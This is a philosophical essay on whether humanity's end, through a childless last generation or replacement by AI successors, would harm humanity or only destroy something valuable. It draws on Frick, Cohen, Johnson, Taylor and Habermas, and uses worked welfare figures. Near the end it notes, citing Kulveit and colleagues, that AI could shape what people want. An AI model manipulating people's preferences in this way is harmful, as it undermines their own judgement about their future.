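Humanity, understood as a civilisation, could continue through its AI successors long after the last human died, but it would end if repeated redesign eventually removed what they had inherited from humans. To judge whether replacement had set it back, we would need to know how long human descendants would have kept the same culture, since humans have also forgotten most of their own past.

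## Losing something valuable without harming anyone

In May 1945 a fire in a Berlin flak tower destroyed three paintings by Caravaggio, including the first version of his *Saint Matthew and the Angel*. The world lost something valuable, but few people would say that the paintings are worse off. Perhaps the end of humanity would be a loss of this kind, even if it harmed nobody and humanity had no interests of its own.

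### Having value and having a good

Having final value is different from having interests, which philosophers also call having a good of one's own. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates the two with the example of the Nazi Party. He thinks things could go well or badly for the party, but that this gives us no reason to want them to go well. Ruth has both final value and a good of her own. The Caravaggio seems to have had final value but no interests. Johnson had to show that humanity has interests, as Ruth does, whereas someone who compares humanity to the painting only has to show that humanity is worth caring about.

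Nebel thinks that even artworks can fare badly. On his view, chipping a sculpture is bad for it, and grinding it up is worse. If he is right, it might be easy to show that extinction is bad for humanity. But we would need to know what is good for a sculpture, and Nebel suggests that this may depend on the artist's intentions or on the features that make the work valuable. If it depends on what makes the work valuable, then saying that the fire was bad for the Caravaggio only repeats that the fire destroyed something valuable. In the same way, if humanity had an interest in continuing only because it is valuable, that interest could not explain why humanity's end would be a loss.

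### Frick's argument

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should bring about as many happy lives as possible. Frick rejects this, partly because it gives us no reason to care how long humanity lasts. Suppose 800 billion people, each with a life worth 50 units of welfare, could live either in 100 successive generations or all at once, spread over many planets, with nobody after them. The total is 40,000 billion units either way, so someone who cares only about the number of happy lives has no reason to prefer the longer history.

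Frick also doubts that we have any general reason to create happy people, and his doctoral dissertation defends the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. He therefore needs a reason for humanity to continue that isn't also a reason for everyone to have as many happy children as possible.

He finds it in the final value of humanity, which he compares to that of natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He thinks humanity is special because of its capacity for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its ability to make and appreciate art, music and science, and its sense of history.

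If we value a thing for its own sake, we may cherish, protect, respect or savour it, but Frick points out that none of these responses commits us to wanting more things like it. Finneron-Burns agrees and gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve for future visitors without wanting more Sphinxes. Frick concludes that the right response to humanity's value includes a disposition to ensure its survival, but not to increase its numbers. This lets him agree with Narveson that we need not create happy lives, and with Glover that it would be terrible if everyone took the drug.

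The argument is less persuasive to someone who doubts that humanity has final value. A sceptic could say that paintings matter only because people enjoy them, and that nobody would be left to enjoy humanity. A case that the philosopher Richard Routley described in 1973 challenges the first claim. The last person alive sets about destroying every animal and plant. Most people think that he acts badly, though no human being will ever miss them. Many would feel the same if the last woman in the childless case burned down the Louvre just before she died. This suggests that things can matter when nobody is left to enjoy them, but it does not show that humanity is one of those things.

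### A forest and its trees

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that human mortality undermines Frick's comparison of humanity to the Sphinx, which does not die. If he means that valuing humans does not commit us to creating more of them, then we could value humans fully and still let the last ones die childless. Frick told her that he does not intend this. If he means humanity as a whole, she says, his remark about not wanting more instances makes little sense, because there can only be one humanity, and even groups on separate planets would be part of it. Humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx, because we can preserve a forest only by planting new trees as the old ones die. So preserving humanity does commit us to creating more humans.

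Frick can accept this without giving up much. A woman who loves her thatched cottage has to replace the straw every few decades, but she has no reason to add another storey. Likewise, someone who values humanity has a reason to want enough new people to keep it going, but that reason doesn't extend to wanting more. If each of the next 100 generations had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, the world would lose 36,000 billion units of welfare on the total view. On Frick's view, humanity could survive just as well, so his reason for preserving it gives no ground for regret. His distinction between preserving and multiplying therefore holds, as long as he applies it to the size of humanity and not to the number of humanities.

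Finneron-Burns also asks how many people it takes to make up humanity. The answer need not be an exact number, but Frick's list gives a rough guide. A few thousand people might keep the species alive, but they could hardly sustain modern science.

The comparison with thatch need not insult children by implying that their parents wanted them only as spare parts. People have always had children partly to inherit a farm or carry on a name, and can love them for their own sakes once they are born. On Frick's view, humanity gives us the reason to want new people, but the reasons to treat them well come from the people themselves.

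### How well humanity has to do

For Frick, humanity's value gives us a reason to ensure that it flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". He thinks the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be outweighed or cancelled if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

If misery cancels the reason to preserve humanity, a humanity of wretched people is no longer worth preserving. If misery only outweighs that reason, humanity keeps its value but the suffering counts for more. The second view is easier to believe, because people in a labour camp still tell jokes and argue about right and wrong, which are among the things Frick values in humanity.

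Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that such views provide no way to determine how much humanity's value weighs against people's welfare. Suppose there will be 800 billion future people, and each life is either just worth living, at 1 unit of welfare, or just not worth living, at −1. He assumes that survival is better than extinction if every life is at 1, and worse if every life is at −1. If the good lives are changed into bad ones one at a time, and only welfare counts, survival stops being better at the halfway point, when total welfare reaches zero.

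Someone who thinks that humanity has additional value could say that survival stops being better as soon as the total falls below zero. The additional value would then be very small, since it would decide between survival and extinction only when the total is exactly zero. If survival instead stops being better at some lower total, Fanciullo sees no principled reason to put that point at 410 billion bad lives rather than 430 billion. He considers the reply that survival and extinction might be imprecisely equal over part of the range. Einstein and Bach, for example, may be imprecisely equal in genius, since neither seems greater and one more paper from Einstein would not have put him ahead. But survival would still have to become definitely worse at some point, and Fanciullo thinks that any choice of that point would be arbitrary.

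We usually can't say exactly how much of one kind of value outweighs another. A museum director would let a Caravaggio burn rather than lose a firefighter, but she might accept some sprained ankles to save it. She can't say how many would be too many, but that doesn't mean the painting has no value of its own. Fanciullo also underrates the first option. People who are neutral about adding happy lives do not think that 800 billion lives at 1 unit make survival better than extinction. For them, humanity's additional value would be the only reason to want humanity to survive.

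### Keeping what we already have

Caravaggio painted two versions of *Saint Matthew and the Angel* for the same altar in Rome. The second still hangs there, but the first has been lost, and most of us regret that even if the second is better. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends this attitude, describing it as a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Nebel quotes his example of someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this person mistreats the statue by regarding it as a mere vessel for beauty.

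Cohen gave several grounds for the bias. We can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to us, as someone might value her grandmother's chipped teapot. He also thought that we should accept some things as given, without trying to improve them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains his essay, describes the bias as not absolute, so a great enough improvement could still justify replacing something. Cohen's idea supports the objection to Shiller that replacing human lives at 50 units with artificial ones at 60 would treat humanity as a vessel for welfare. This objection does not depend on anyone being worse off.

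Nebel has doubts about Cohen's principle. If you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana while acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable, it isn't obvious that you have much to regret. We also have no reason to keep a pleasant sensation going if we could have a more pleasant one instead, or to preserve a sandcastle forever. It may be bad to cut a good conversation short, but that doesn't mean we should prolong it as much as possible. So even if humanity has final value, it may not follow that humanity should last as long as it can. Perhaps it could end well, as a conversation can, though ending with a childless generation that left its physics half-finished would seem more like an interruption.

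Cohen's bias towards what exists also has an odd result once AI has replaced humanity. Suppose the AI successors find a vault of frozen human embryos and could bring people back. Cohen's principle gives them a reason to preserve their own society, since it now exists, but no reason to restore ours. Nebel makes a similar point about the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. He thinks that if we had only a forgery by the medieval philosopher Averroes and could exchange it for the original, we would have reason to do so.

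A thing's history could explain why the original matters. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that even someone who always aims at the best outcome can count historical significance as a source of final value. A new statue that looks slightly better than the old one may then be worth less. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues instead that we have a reason to favour something that somebody is attached to, because we become attached to things that make up part of our lives and severing those attachments is painful. This reason would protect humanity less. Ruth's great-grandchildren might be as attached to the AI systems they grew up with as to other people, and by the last generation attachment might favour the successors.

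### The common world and love for humanity

Jonathan Schell described a related loss in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), his book about nuclear war. He borrowed from Hannah Arendt the idea of a common world, which is there before we are born and which we expect to outlast us. It includes languages, institutions, works of art and the memory of the dead. When Ruth dies in the ordinary way, other people carry on in this world, but extinction would end it. Schell thought that things have their worth for human beings, so he did not count humanity as one more valuable thing alongside paintings and cathedrals. On his view, extinction would remove those for whom anything had been worth something. This explains why the loss seems so much larger than that of any painting, but it also makes it doubtful that humanity could have the value independent of human beings that Frick's comparison with art suggests.

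Another possibility is that we love humanity. In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) includes love among our reasons for wanting human generations to continue, apart from any wish to benefit people. Wallace builds on this idea, saying that we love the human species, not just as a biological group but as one that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. He does not think this love gives us reasons to care directly about future individuals. Similarly, a man who loves his village may hope that children will be born there without having any particular children in mind.

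Suppose that a thousand years from now Earth will be home either to our descendants or to aliens who have no connection with us. Both groups would be equally happy, and neither would have heard of anything we did. If you still hope for the descendants, you seem to care about humanity directly, and not only about welfare or the success of your own projects. That might be love, even if it seems unlikely that anyone loves eight billion strangers, or it might be closer to supporting your hometown team.

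Love would explain why a better substitute does not console us, since a more amusing friend does not make up for a dead one, but not why the end of humanity would be a loss if nobody loved humanity any more. If Glover's drug made people indifferent to one another's future, any reasons that come from love might disappear too. Frick's reason would remain, because it depends on what humanity is like, not on how the last generation feels about it.

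### Complaints and consent

If the end of humanity harmed humanity, whoever caused it might have wronged humanity. But the loss of something valuable need not have a victim. The burnt Caravaggio was not itself wronged, though people who would have liked to see it may have a complaint. In the childless case there are no such people, because the last generation is content and no one comes after it. Someone who thinks it would still be wrong to let humanity end must therefore accept that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, which Finneron-Burns's contractualism rules out.

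The two views also differ over consent. Ruth may refuse life-saving treatment because her life is hers to give up. If humanity has an interest in continuing, perhaps it could give that up too. But humanity has no procedure for making decisions, and a vote of the last generation would leave out all earlier generations.

Consent does not make the loss of something valuable any smaller. In 1990 the Japanese businessman Ryoei Saito paid $82.5 million for Van Gogh's *Portrait of Dr Gachet*, and later talked of having it cremated with him. People were appalled even though he owned it, and his aides explained that he had only been expressing his affection for it. If everyone on Earth had agreed to the cremation, nobody would have had a complaint, but a great painting would still have been destroyed. Frick's view therefore explains Glover's judgement about his drug more easily than the view that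 humanity has an interest it could waive.

But people make up humanity, whereas Saito only owned his painting. Frick values, among other things, people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A last generation that thought carefully and freely decided to have no children would be using the capacity it was bringing to an end. Glover's contented people use that capacity less, since only a drug keeps them from minding that they are childless.

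### Successors with the same capacities

Replacing someone never makes up for the harm to them. If Ruth dies at 40 and a happier stranger moves into her house, she has lost as much as if the house had stayed empty. But whether a substitute can make up for the loss of something valuable depends on what made it valuable.

AI successors might have every capacity on Frick's list. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is valuable for what it can do, such machines could preserve that value. But a valuable thing is different from the features that make it valuable. Caravaggio's first *Saint Matthew* was valuable partly for its handling of light, and although he handled light just as well in other paintings, that one is still gone. Similarly, humanity's capacities may be why we should preserve humanity itself, and not just those capacities. In that case, replacing humanity with successors that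 have the same capacities would mean losing one valuable thing and gaining another.

We can test this by imagining a distant planet whose inhabitants have all the capacities that Frick lists. If only the capacities mattered, news of this planet should make us feel much better about the childless case, since beings who can reason and make music would still exist. The news might comfort us somewhat, but most of us would still think we had lost nearly everything we wanted to keep.

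AI successors differ from the inhabitants of that planet because they would inherit something from us. According to a note by Wallace, Frick thinks the value involves not just our biology but also our sense of history, our cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children. Successors who remembered Ruth and sang her village's songs could preserve the history and traditions better than Frick's imagined humans, who start from nothing in every generation. Relationships between parents and children are harder to preserve, because a system that starts work with a full set of skills has no childhood and no one has to bring it up. Successors would have something like a childhood only if their designers chose to give them one.

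Wallace also worries about using genetic enhancement to improve human nature. He says nearly all meaningful human activities depend on our biological limits, and if we changed those limits too much, the activities might lose the value they have for people like us. The worry applies even more strongly to replacement by machines. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, but people still follow the human championship because they admire what a person can work out at a board in a few hours. Successors who saw the best move at once would not be continuing that achievement. They might do admirable things within their own limits, but this would be a new source of value.

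Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* connects the question to theories about what each of us is. If we are human organisms, no AI system could be one of us. If we are minds, as many people seem to assume when they say they would go wherever their brain went, then some AI systems might be, and a future in which only they survived might not count as our extinction. This matters if our reason for wanting humanity to survive is that it is ours. But what each member is does not settle what a group can include. Even if Ruth is an organism, the valuable thing might be a civilisation that machines could join.

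AI successors that inherited our culture could preserve much of the value that Frick describes, but probably not all of it. Even if people could build the improved machines that Dietrich hoped for, Cohen's bias would give us some reason to regret losing flawed humanity, though the improvement might outweigh that reason. The small human communities that Shiller would allow could satisfy Frick's reason if they flourished, because it is a reason to preserve humanity, not to enlarge it.

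## What a collective interest in continuation would commit one to

Frick can regret the end of humanity as the loss of something valuable without supposing that it harms anything. Anyone who thinks that it harms humanity itself has to believe that humanity has a collective interest in continuing, and the arguments for such an interest are weak. If humanity does have one and we ought to take it into account, we could object to the childless case on humanity's behalf, and also to the replacement case if humanity is a species, but we would also have to accept some less welcome conclusions.

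### Births and refusals

If humanity has a weighty interest in continuing, people could have a duty to have children. Sandler and Crane cite the environmental philosopher Bryan Norton's axiom that the continuance of the human species is a good thing and that every generation must "do what is necessary to perpetuate that good". As long as most people have children anyway, they need do nothing extra to follow this axiom. If births kept falling, as in Swanson and Tayman's projection, following it would eventually require people to have more children.

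Johnson says that our obligation to humanity has implications for "whether and how we manage our numbers". He seems to be thinking of overpopulation, since he worries about eroded soil and food shortages, and in a crowded world the duty might be to have fewer children. Whether it called for fewer children or more, humanity would have a claim on a decision that most of us think belongs to the couple.

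The best reply is that even a very great interest need not oblige other people to serve it with their bodies. A man dying of kidney failure has such an interest in a transplant, yet a stranger with a matching kidney does no wrong by refusing to donate it. Pregnancy also has risks, and it usually leads to twenty years of raising a child. If the patient cannot demand a kidney, it is hard to see how humanity could demand that anyone have children. It might still have a claim to less demanding help, such as taxes to pay for nurseries, so that people who want children can afford them.

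This reply becomes harder to accept as the population shrinks. Among billions of people, no couple's decision affects whether humanity continues. But if only fifty couples young enough to have children were left, and none wanted any, each refusal would matter a great deal, so any duty to have children would be heaviest for those few people. The kidney comparison also depends on the burden being bodily. If clinics had kept frozen embryos, and machines could carry them to term and bring the children up well, the last generation could keep humanity going with almost no burden to themselves. Stopping the machines would then be more like refusing to throw a drowning man a lifebelt, and someone who believes in the collective interest should think it wrong. Narveson would object that, unlike the drowning man, the people who would have been born do not exist, so there is nobody to rescue.

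Believers in a collective interest in continuation must also say that an end can harm humanity even if every human being freely chooses it. Johnson accepts this. In a note, he imagines a policy that gives future people very affluent lives while the human race gradually dies out, which is close to the childless case. He says that humanity's interests are clearly at stake, and argues that they do not conflict with those of the affluent future people. Under a more frugal policy those people would never exist and so would lose nothing, which means that only people already living would have to give anything up.

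Many people will be glad to accept this commitment, since it lets them say who is harmed when everyone takes Glover's drug. We are used to the idea that people can choose what is bad for them, as Johnson's teenage smoker does. But the smoker will have an older self who coughs and wishes he had stopped, whereas humanity has no later stage that could be worse off after the last contented person dies. The comparison with smoking therefore fits extinction much less well than it fits the Risky Policy, which leaves people alive to suffer the catastrophe.

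Someone who believes that humanity has an interest in continuing can soften the commitment by saying that the last generation would harm humanity without doing wrong, as a new bakery harms an old one by taking its customers. They must still explain why that generation may end what earlier generations built and handed on to it. The likeliest answer is that each person has a right not to have children, and that people do not lose this right when everyone uses it at once. On this view, humanity's end could be a harm that nobody was entitled to prevent by force.

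### Sacrificing people for humanity

Johnson knows that politicians have often demanded sacrifices in the name of a greater whole, and he is "thoroughly disgusted" by the thought of sacrificing innocent people for the supposed good of the human race. Communists, fascists and religious extremists have called for sacrifices to bring about the kind of human life they favoured, and the Nazis presented their eugenics as a way to protect the health of their part of humanity. If we can do no better than that, he says, we would serve future generations better by disregarding them. He recommends that we avoid damaging the human gene pool but not try to improve it, because we lack the knowledge and often the moral character to do so.

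Yet Johnson also thinks that if *Homo sapiens* would otherwise certainly die out, its survival should come before the interests of many individual people. He thinks we should sacrifice individuals to improve the species' long-term prospects if the alternative is extinction or massive misery, but not if humanity could respect their vital interests with only a slight loss to itself. He admits that he cannot say what "slight" means. In his example, we might have to choose between feeding children who are starving now and protecting the soil that will feed people later. He thinks neither utilitarian calculations nor moral rules can settle how many lives to trade for how much soil.

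Johnson's concession is easy to accept in a catastrophe. If an asteroid is about to kill everybody, asking some people to risk their lives would save billions of others, which might justify the request without any appeal to a collective interest. The concession matters most, and is hardest to accept, in the childless case, where extinction is also certain but nobody else's life is in danger. Any sacrifice there would be only for the sake of humanity, or of people who do not yet exist, whom Johnson regards as later parts of humanity.

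If people have rights, humanity's interest in continuing could be greater than any person's without entitling anyone to kill for it. Similarly, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for her organs, even to save five patients, although five lives are a greater interest than one. But many people who believe in rights also think that a right can give way when enough is at stake, for example if killing one innocent person were the only way to save a million. They need to know how much humanity's continuation is worth compared with people's lives. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns asks whether any value humanity has could outweigh the suffering of the people who make it up, and says she is not sure.

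### What the interest would have to be worth

An example shows how large the interest would have to be. Suppose, in the childless case, that there are 8 billion people whose lives are worth 50 units each, and that humanity will certainly end unless somebody acts. A government proposes a programme that would reduce the value of each person's life by 5 units and give humanity a 5% chance of continuing.

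**total cost = 8 billion × 5 = 40 billion units**

**value of continuation needed to cover the cost = 40 billion ÷ 0.05 = 800 billion units**

The people alive have 400 billion units of welfare in total. If we count only humanity's own interest, the programme is worthwhile only if continuation is worth more than 800 billion units, or twice the welfare of everyone alive. This figure is how much of people's welfare we should be willing to give up for humanity's interest, and it does not imply that humanity enjoys anything.

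On the total view, the programme is easy to justify. A hundred more generations would have 40,000 billion units of welfare, and a 5% chance of that is worth 2,000 billion, fifty times the cost. A collective interest is therefore needed to justify the programme only if the welfare of future people does not count, and it would then have to be enormous.

It is hard to see what would justify an enormous figure for the value of humanity's continuation. If humanity counted as one more subject with a life like anyone else's, its continuation might be worth 50 units, and a 5% chance of it would be worth 2.5. If its continuation were worth as much as the welfare of everyone now alive, the chance would be worth 20 billion units, half of what the programme would take from people. The programme would then be justified only if it took less than 2.5 units from each person. Johnson would reject this calculation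 because he thinks we cannot weigh the interests of humanity against those of persons on a single scale. But a government has to adopt the programme or not, and anyone who would adopt it for humanity's sake alone is treating continuation as worth more than 800 billion units.

A figure that large would also justify much worse things if only the totals mattered. Suppose a tyrant could painlessly kill half of the population, and each victim would lose 25 units, for a total of 100 billion. If continuation were worth 800 billion, the killing would be justified as long as it raised the chance of continuation by more than 12.5 percentage points. Someone who believes in a collective interest in continuation can reasonably rule this out, but only by appealing to rights. On the resulting view, it is wrong to kill people for humanity's sake but permissible to ask them to give up a good deal of comfort.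 In the government example, contented people would lose a tenth of their welfare for a one-in-twenty chance of something that none of them wants.

### Length without good lives

If a species does well by being long-lasting, numerous and adaptable, as Sandler and Crane suggest, people's welfare would matter only as far as it helped the species. Caring about a person does not require caring about each of her future cells, and a surgeon will amputate a gangrenous toe to save her. If people are to humanity as cells are to a person, it is unclear why we should refuse a century of misery that would give humanity a longer history.

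Suppose we could have either 100 more generations of 8 billion people with 50 units of welfare each, or 200 generations of 10 billion with 1 unit each. The shorter future contains 40,000 billion units and the longer one only 2,000 billion, so even the total view, which leads to the repugnant conclusion, favours the shorter one. But a species with an interest in lasting longer and having more members would do better in the longer one.

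Johnson wants quality to matter too, but Sandler and Crane point out that he cannot simply appeal to the quality of individual lives, because in his argument future individuals matter only as parts of the species.

We might get further by thinking of humanity as a civilisation, because we judge civilisations by more than how long they last. Classical Athens lasted a fairly short time, and we admire it for its drama, philosophy and buildings. But much of its wealth came from silver mines that slaves worked in terrible conditions. If Athens flourished in spite of that, then a civilisation's good can differ from the good of its people, as a believer in collective interests needs it to. But then a civilisation could also have an interest in slavery. If we say instead that Athens did not flourish because so many of its people were miserable, we are judging the civilisation partly by its members'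 welfare, and to that extent its interest is not separate from theirs.

### Every species, and every language and church

Johnson's argument doesn't depend on anything special about human beings. Sandler and Crane infer that if *Homo sapiens* has a claim on us as a living thing, the wolf and the bacterium *E. coli* have equally strong claims. Future people would matter only as future parts of their species, and a future stinging nettle is as much a part of its species as a future person is of ours. There may be trillions of species and organisms to consider, so human interests would nearly always be outweighed, and an argument meant to secure our concern for future people could leave them with almost none.

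Johnson says that humans have greater moral significance than deer, and his wider theory gives each thing weight in proportion to its interests. But Sandler and Crane reply that any extra concern for humanity would have to rest on something other than its being alive. If we give humanity more weight because people can reason and make music, we are relying on the features that Frick values, and these can matter whether or not a species has interests.

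Guinea worm tests the view that every species has an interest in continuing. The worm grows up to a metre long inside a person and comes out slowly through a painful blister. Health workers have spent decades trying to eradicate it, and have reduced human cases from millions a year to a handful. If the view is right, they are about to do the worm's species the greatest harm there is. Most of us do not think there is any harm to the species that sparing children this pain would have to outweigh.

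Many human groups are dying out, and they are more like humanity than worms are. In 2008 Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of the Alaskan language Eyak, died in Anchorage. None of her nine children had learned it, since they grew up when many people looked down on native languages. That contempt harmed Eyak speakers, and it must have been lonely for Jones to have nobody left to talk to in her first language. The world also lost a valuable language. If contempt had played no part, and Eyak families had switched to another language as gradually and contentedly as Etruscan families may have switched to Latin, the loss of a valuable language would have been the only loss. Saying that the end was also bad for Eyak itself adds nothing, because a language cannot fare well or badly.

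A language community is a better candidate. In *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defends Quebec's efforts to remain French-speaking. Quebec's laws prevented French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French and banned commercial signs in any other language. Taylor thinks the main purpose of such policies is to ensure that there will be people who want to speak French. Justifying them as we justify protecting clean air, by treating French as a resource that individuals may want to use, would leave this purpose out. The policies "actively seek to create members of the community", so they cannot be only a service to people who already exist.

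This is about as close as mainstream political philosophy comes to a collective interest in continuation. But Taylor presents survival as a goal that Quebeckers share, so he does not need French culture to be a subject that would be worse off if it disappeared. He also holds that a society seeking to survive may restrict lesser privileges, such as choosing the language of a shop sign, if it has a strong reason, but may not override fundamental rights, such as those to life, liberty and free speech. Applied to a shrinking humanity, his distinction would allow a government to spend heavily on helping parents but not to force anyone to have children.

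In a reply to the essay, printed with it in *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to treating cultures like endangered species. He thinks we protect ways of life for the sake of the people whose identities they shape. A culture normally continues because it convinces the young that it is worth carrying on. A state can make this possible, but guaranteeing the culture's survival would take away its members' freedom "to say yes or no", which they need to make the culture their own. He thinks this applies even to fairly closed communities like the Amish. Minorities can still have strong claims to support, for example because a majority took over their country, but these are claims to equal treatment for their members.

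The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raises a similar worry in the same book. He compares a generation that imposes its way of life on the next to parents who press an arranged marriage on an unwilling daughter. But he admits that adults cannot avoid shaping children's values, because children do not start out with values of their own. If we make a culture that our descendants want to keep, it will survive without anyone overriding their wishes.

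Habermas's objection applies in part to humanity. Having a child does not take away any freedom the child already had, so we do not impose continuation on future people as we might impose a language on them. The pressure would fall on the living, because if humanity's interest required each generation to replace itself, no generation would be free to refuse, and having children would be more like military service than like passing on a tradition. But Habermas expects people who leave one culture to take up another. Someone who gives up Eyak still speaks English, but if humanity gives up continuing, nobody is left to be free or to belong to anything. Anyone who protects cultures for the sake of their members may well regret that no culture has any members left, even though the end would not be worse for anybody.

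The Shakers are a useful case because nobody forced them to decline. Ann Lee brought this celibate Christian movement to America in 1774. According to Deseret News' *The last Shakers*, it had 5,000 members at its peak, fewer than 1,000 by 1900 and 92 by 1936. Shakers have no children and do little to win converts, so they depend on people who choose to join. One of their last two communities, at Canterbury in New Hampshire, decided to stop admitting new members, while the other, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, stayed open. The Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026) reports that Carpenter's death at 88 left two members, Brother Arnold Hadd and one who had joined the year before, and a novice.

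Hadd wants the Shakers to live on, and told the Associated Press (2017) that every day "the prayers go up" for people to come, though none of those who had joined in the previous decade had stayed. His hope gives other people some reason to wish the community well. But if the church itself had a weighty interest in continuing, everyone who tried the life for a year and left would have set that interest back, and so would the members at Canterbury. Few people would think that any of them had wronged the church.

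The Shakers would probably have had far more members if they had allowed marriage, but they never did. A church of married people might have lasted much longer, but to the Shakers it would not have been the same church. So if the Shakers have a collective interest, it must be in continuing as they are, and they would rather dwindle than allow marriage. Perhaps humanity could also have ideals worth more than its survival, although a church can more easily adopt celibacy because it can recruit other people's children.

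States seem to have no such interest either. In August 1990 East Germany's first freely elected parliament voted to join West Germany, and in October the country ceased to exist. Many of its citizens lost their jobs and missed parts of their old lives, but hardly anyone thinks the state itself was a further victim. When Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland in the eighteenth century, they committed a great wrong, but we can explain it by what they did to the Poles.

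### When the successors form a collective

AI successors could have collective interests too. Johnson defines life by what a thing does, not by what it is made of, and he expects that living things on other planets will not have DNA. A population of AI systems that took in energy, repaired its machines and replaced its members could fit his definition, and might fit it better than humanity does. When one computer in a well-run network fails, others take over its work within seconds. This is more like Ruth's heart beating faster when she loses blood than anything humanity did during the Black Death.

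Anyone who objects to replacement on behalf of the human species would therefore also have to consider the successors' collective. After five generations of the gradual replacement described earlier, there are 4 billion humans and 4 billion AI successors. If the humans decided to have more children and build no more successors, they would protect their own species' interest in continuing but set back the other collective's. So if collectives' interests in continuing give us a reason not to begin the replacement, they would later give us a reason not to reverse it. Johnson's definition also does not require consciousness, so the successors' collective could have interests even if no machine in it had ever felt anything.

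We can avoid that last result by requiring a collective to have conscious members, but the successors in the replacement case are conscious. People might reply that they may put their own collective first, as Williams's resisters do. This is plausible, but loyalty would give them a reason to favour humanity even if humanity had no interests, so the collective interest adds little to the argument.

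If humanity is a civilisation, AI successors may join it rather than form a second collective. But Appiah says that paying unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific would not give French Canadians what they want, because they want their own descendants to carry it on. Eight million conscious machines that a company had programmed to speak Quebec French would presumably not satisfy them either, though machines that had grown up in Quebec families might.

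### Weaker versions

Someone who finds these commitments too demanding can adopt a weaker version of the interest. The table shows how three weaker versions apply to extinction and to replacement by AI, assuming that humanity is a species. If humanity is instead a civilisation that the AI successors join, replacement does not end it.

| Humanity has an interest in continuing | Childless case | Replacement case |
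|---|---|---|
| which gives way to serious individual interests | Harms humanity, but nobody has to have children to prevent it | Harms humanity, but conscious successors' lives count against undoing it |
| only if it would flourish | Harms humanity if its future would have been good | Harms humanity if its future would have been good, however well the successors do |
| only while its members endorse continuing | Does no harm if people's contentment counts as their own view | Does no harm if people welcome the successors, but harms humanity if most of them want humans to continue |

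If humanity's interest gives way to serious individual interests, nobody may kill for it or force anyone to become a parent. Both cases would still be bad in the sense that humanity would be worse off, but its interest could hardly determine what anyone should do about them. When people do not want children, almost every effective way of keeping humanity going requires somebody to sacrifice a serious interest. The programme that takes a tenth of everyone's welfare may already go too far. There would still be a reason to avoid ending humanity carelessly, and to pay for stored embryos or cheap nurseries. That could be enough for someone who agrees with Glover that a contented end would be terrible but would not want the police to prevent it.

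Making the interest depend on flourishing deals with the problem of length, because humanity then has no interest in a thousand wretched generations. Frick similarly thinks we have no reason to preserve a humanity that merely survives. Humanity is still harmed in the childless case if the people who would have followed would have lived well together. It is also harmed by replacement, unless human life alongside the machines would have become too idle or powerless to count as flourishing.

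Johnson says that affirming one's life does not mean hanging on to it at all costs, and that a mother who gives up her life for her child may be affirming what mattered most in it. A supporter of succession could extend this remark about individuals to humanity and argue that, if AI systems are our children, perhaps we could make way for them in the same spirit. But the mother gives her life to save a child who would otherwise die, and the successors do not need humans to disappear to live. She also decides for herself, whereas humanity would give way through billions of separate decisions that most people had made for other reasons.

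A collective interest in continuation that depends on the members' endorsement fits the Shakers best. Hadd and his companions want their church to go on, so its end would set back an interest of theirs, while the members at Canterbury had accepted the end of their community. This version avoids most of the difficult commitments, because nobody has to keep a language, a church or a species going for its own sake after everyone concerned has stopped caring about it. It also allows us to object to replacement if most people want humans to continue but have too few children because each leaves it to others.

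If humanity's interest in continuing depends on what people want, a childless end does not harm humanity when people are content to be the last. We could refuse to count contentment caused by a drug, and then humanity's end would still harm it in Glover's version of the case, where a drug stops people from minding. But that would not cover a generation that took no drug, thought the matter over and agreed to have no children. Replacement raises a similar difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could shape what people want, so it may be hard to tell whether people who welcome their AI successors have made up their own minds.

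An interest that disappears when the members stop caring is also hardly collective. Each person who wants humanity to continue would be disappointed if it ended, and we can describe that interest fully person by person, as with the singers who want a heated rehearsal room. This version is easy to accept mainly because it is no longer about an interest of humanity's own.

A defender of the collective interest would do better to combine the other two limits and say that humanity has an interest in a flourishing future, but that people's serious interests override it. This view still implies that a freely chosen end would harm humanity, and that other species and lasting groups of AI successors may have claims of the same kind. It also doesn't settle how large the interest is. A person could believe that humanity would be worse off in the childless case, value its continuation as much as the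 lives of everyone now alive (400 billion units), and still have to vote against the government's programme.
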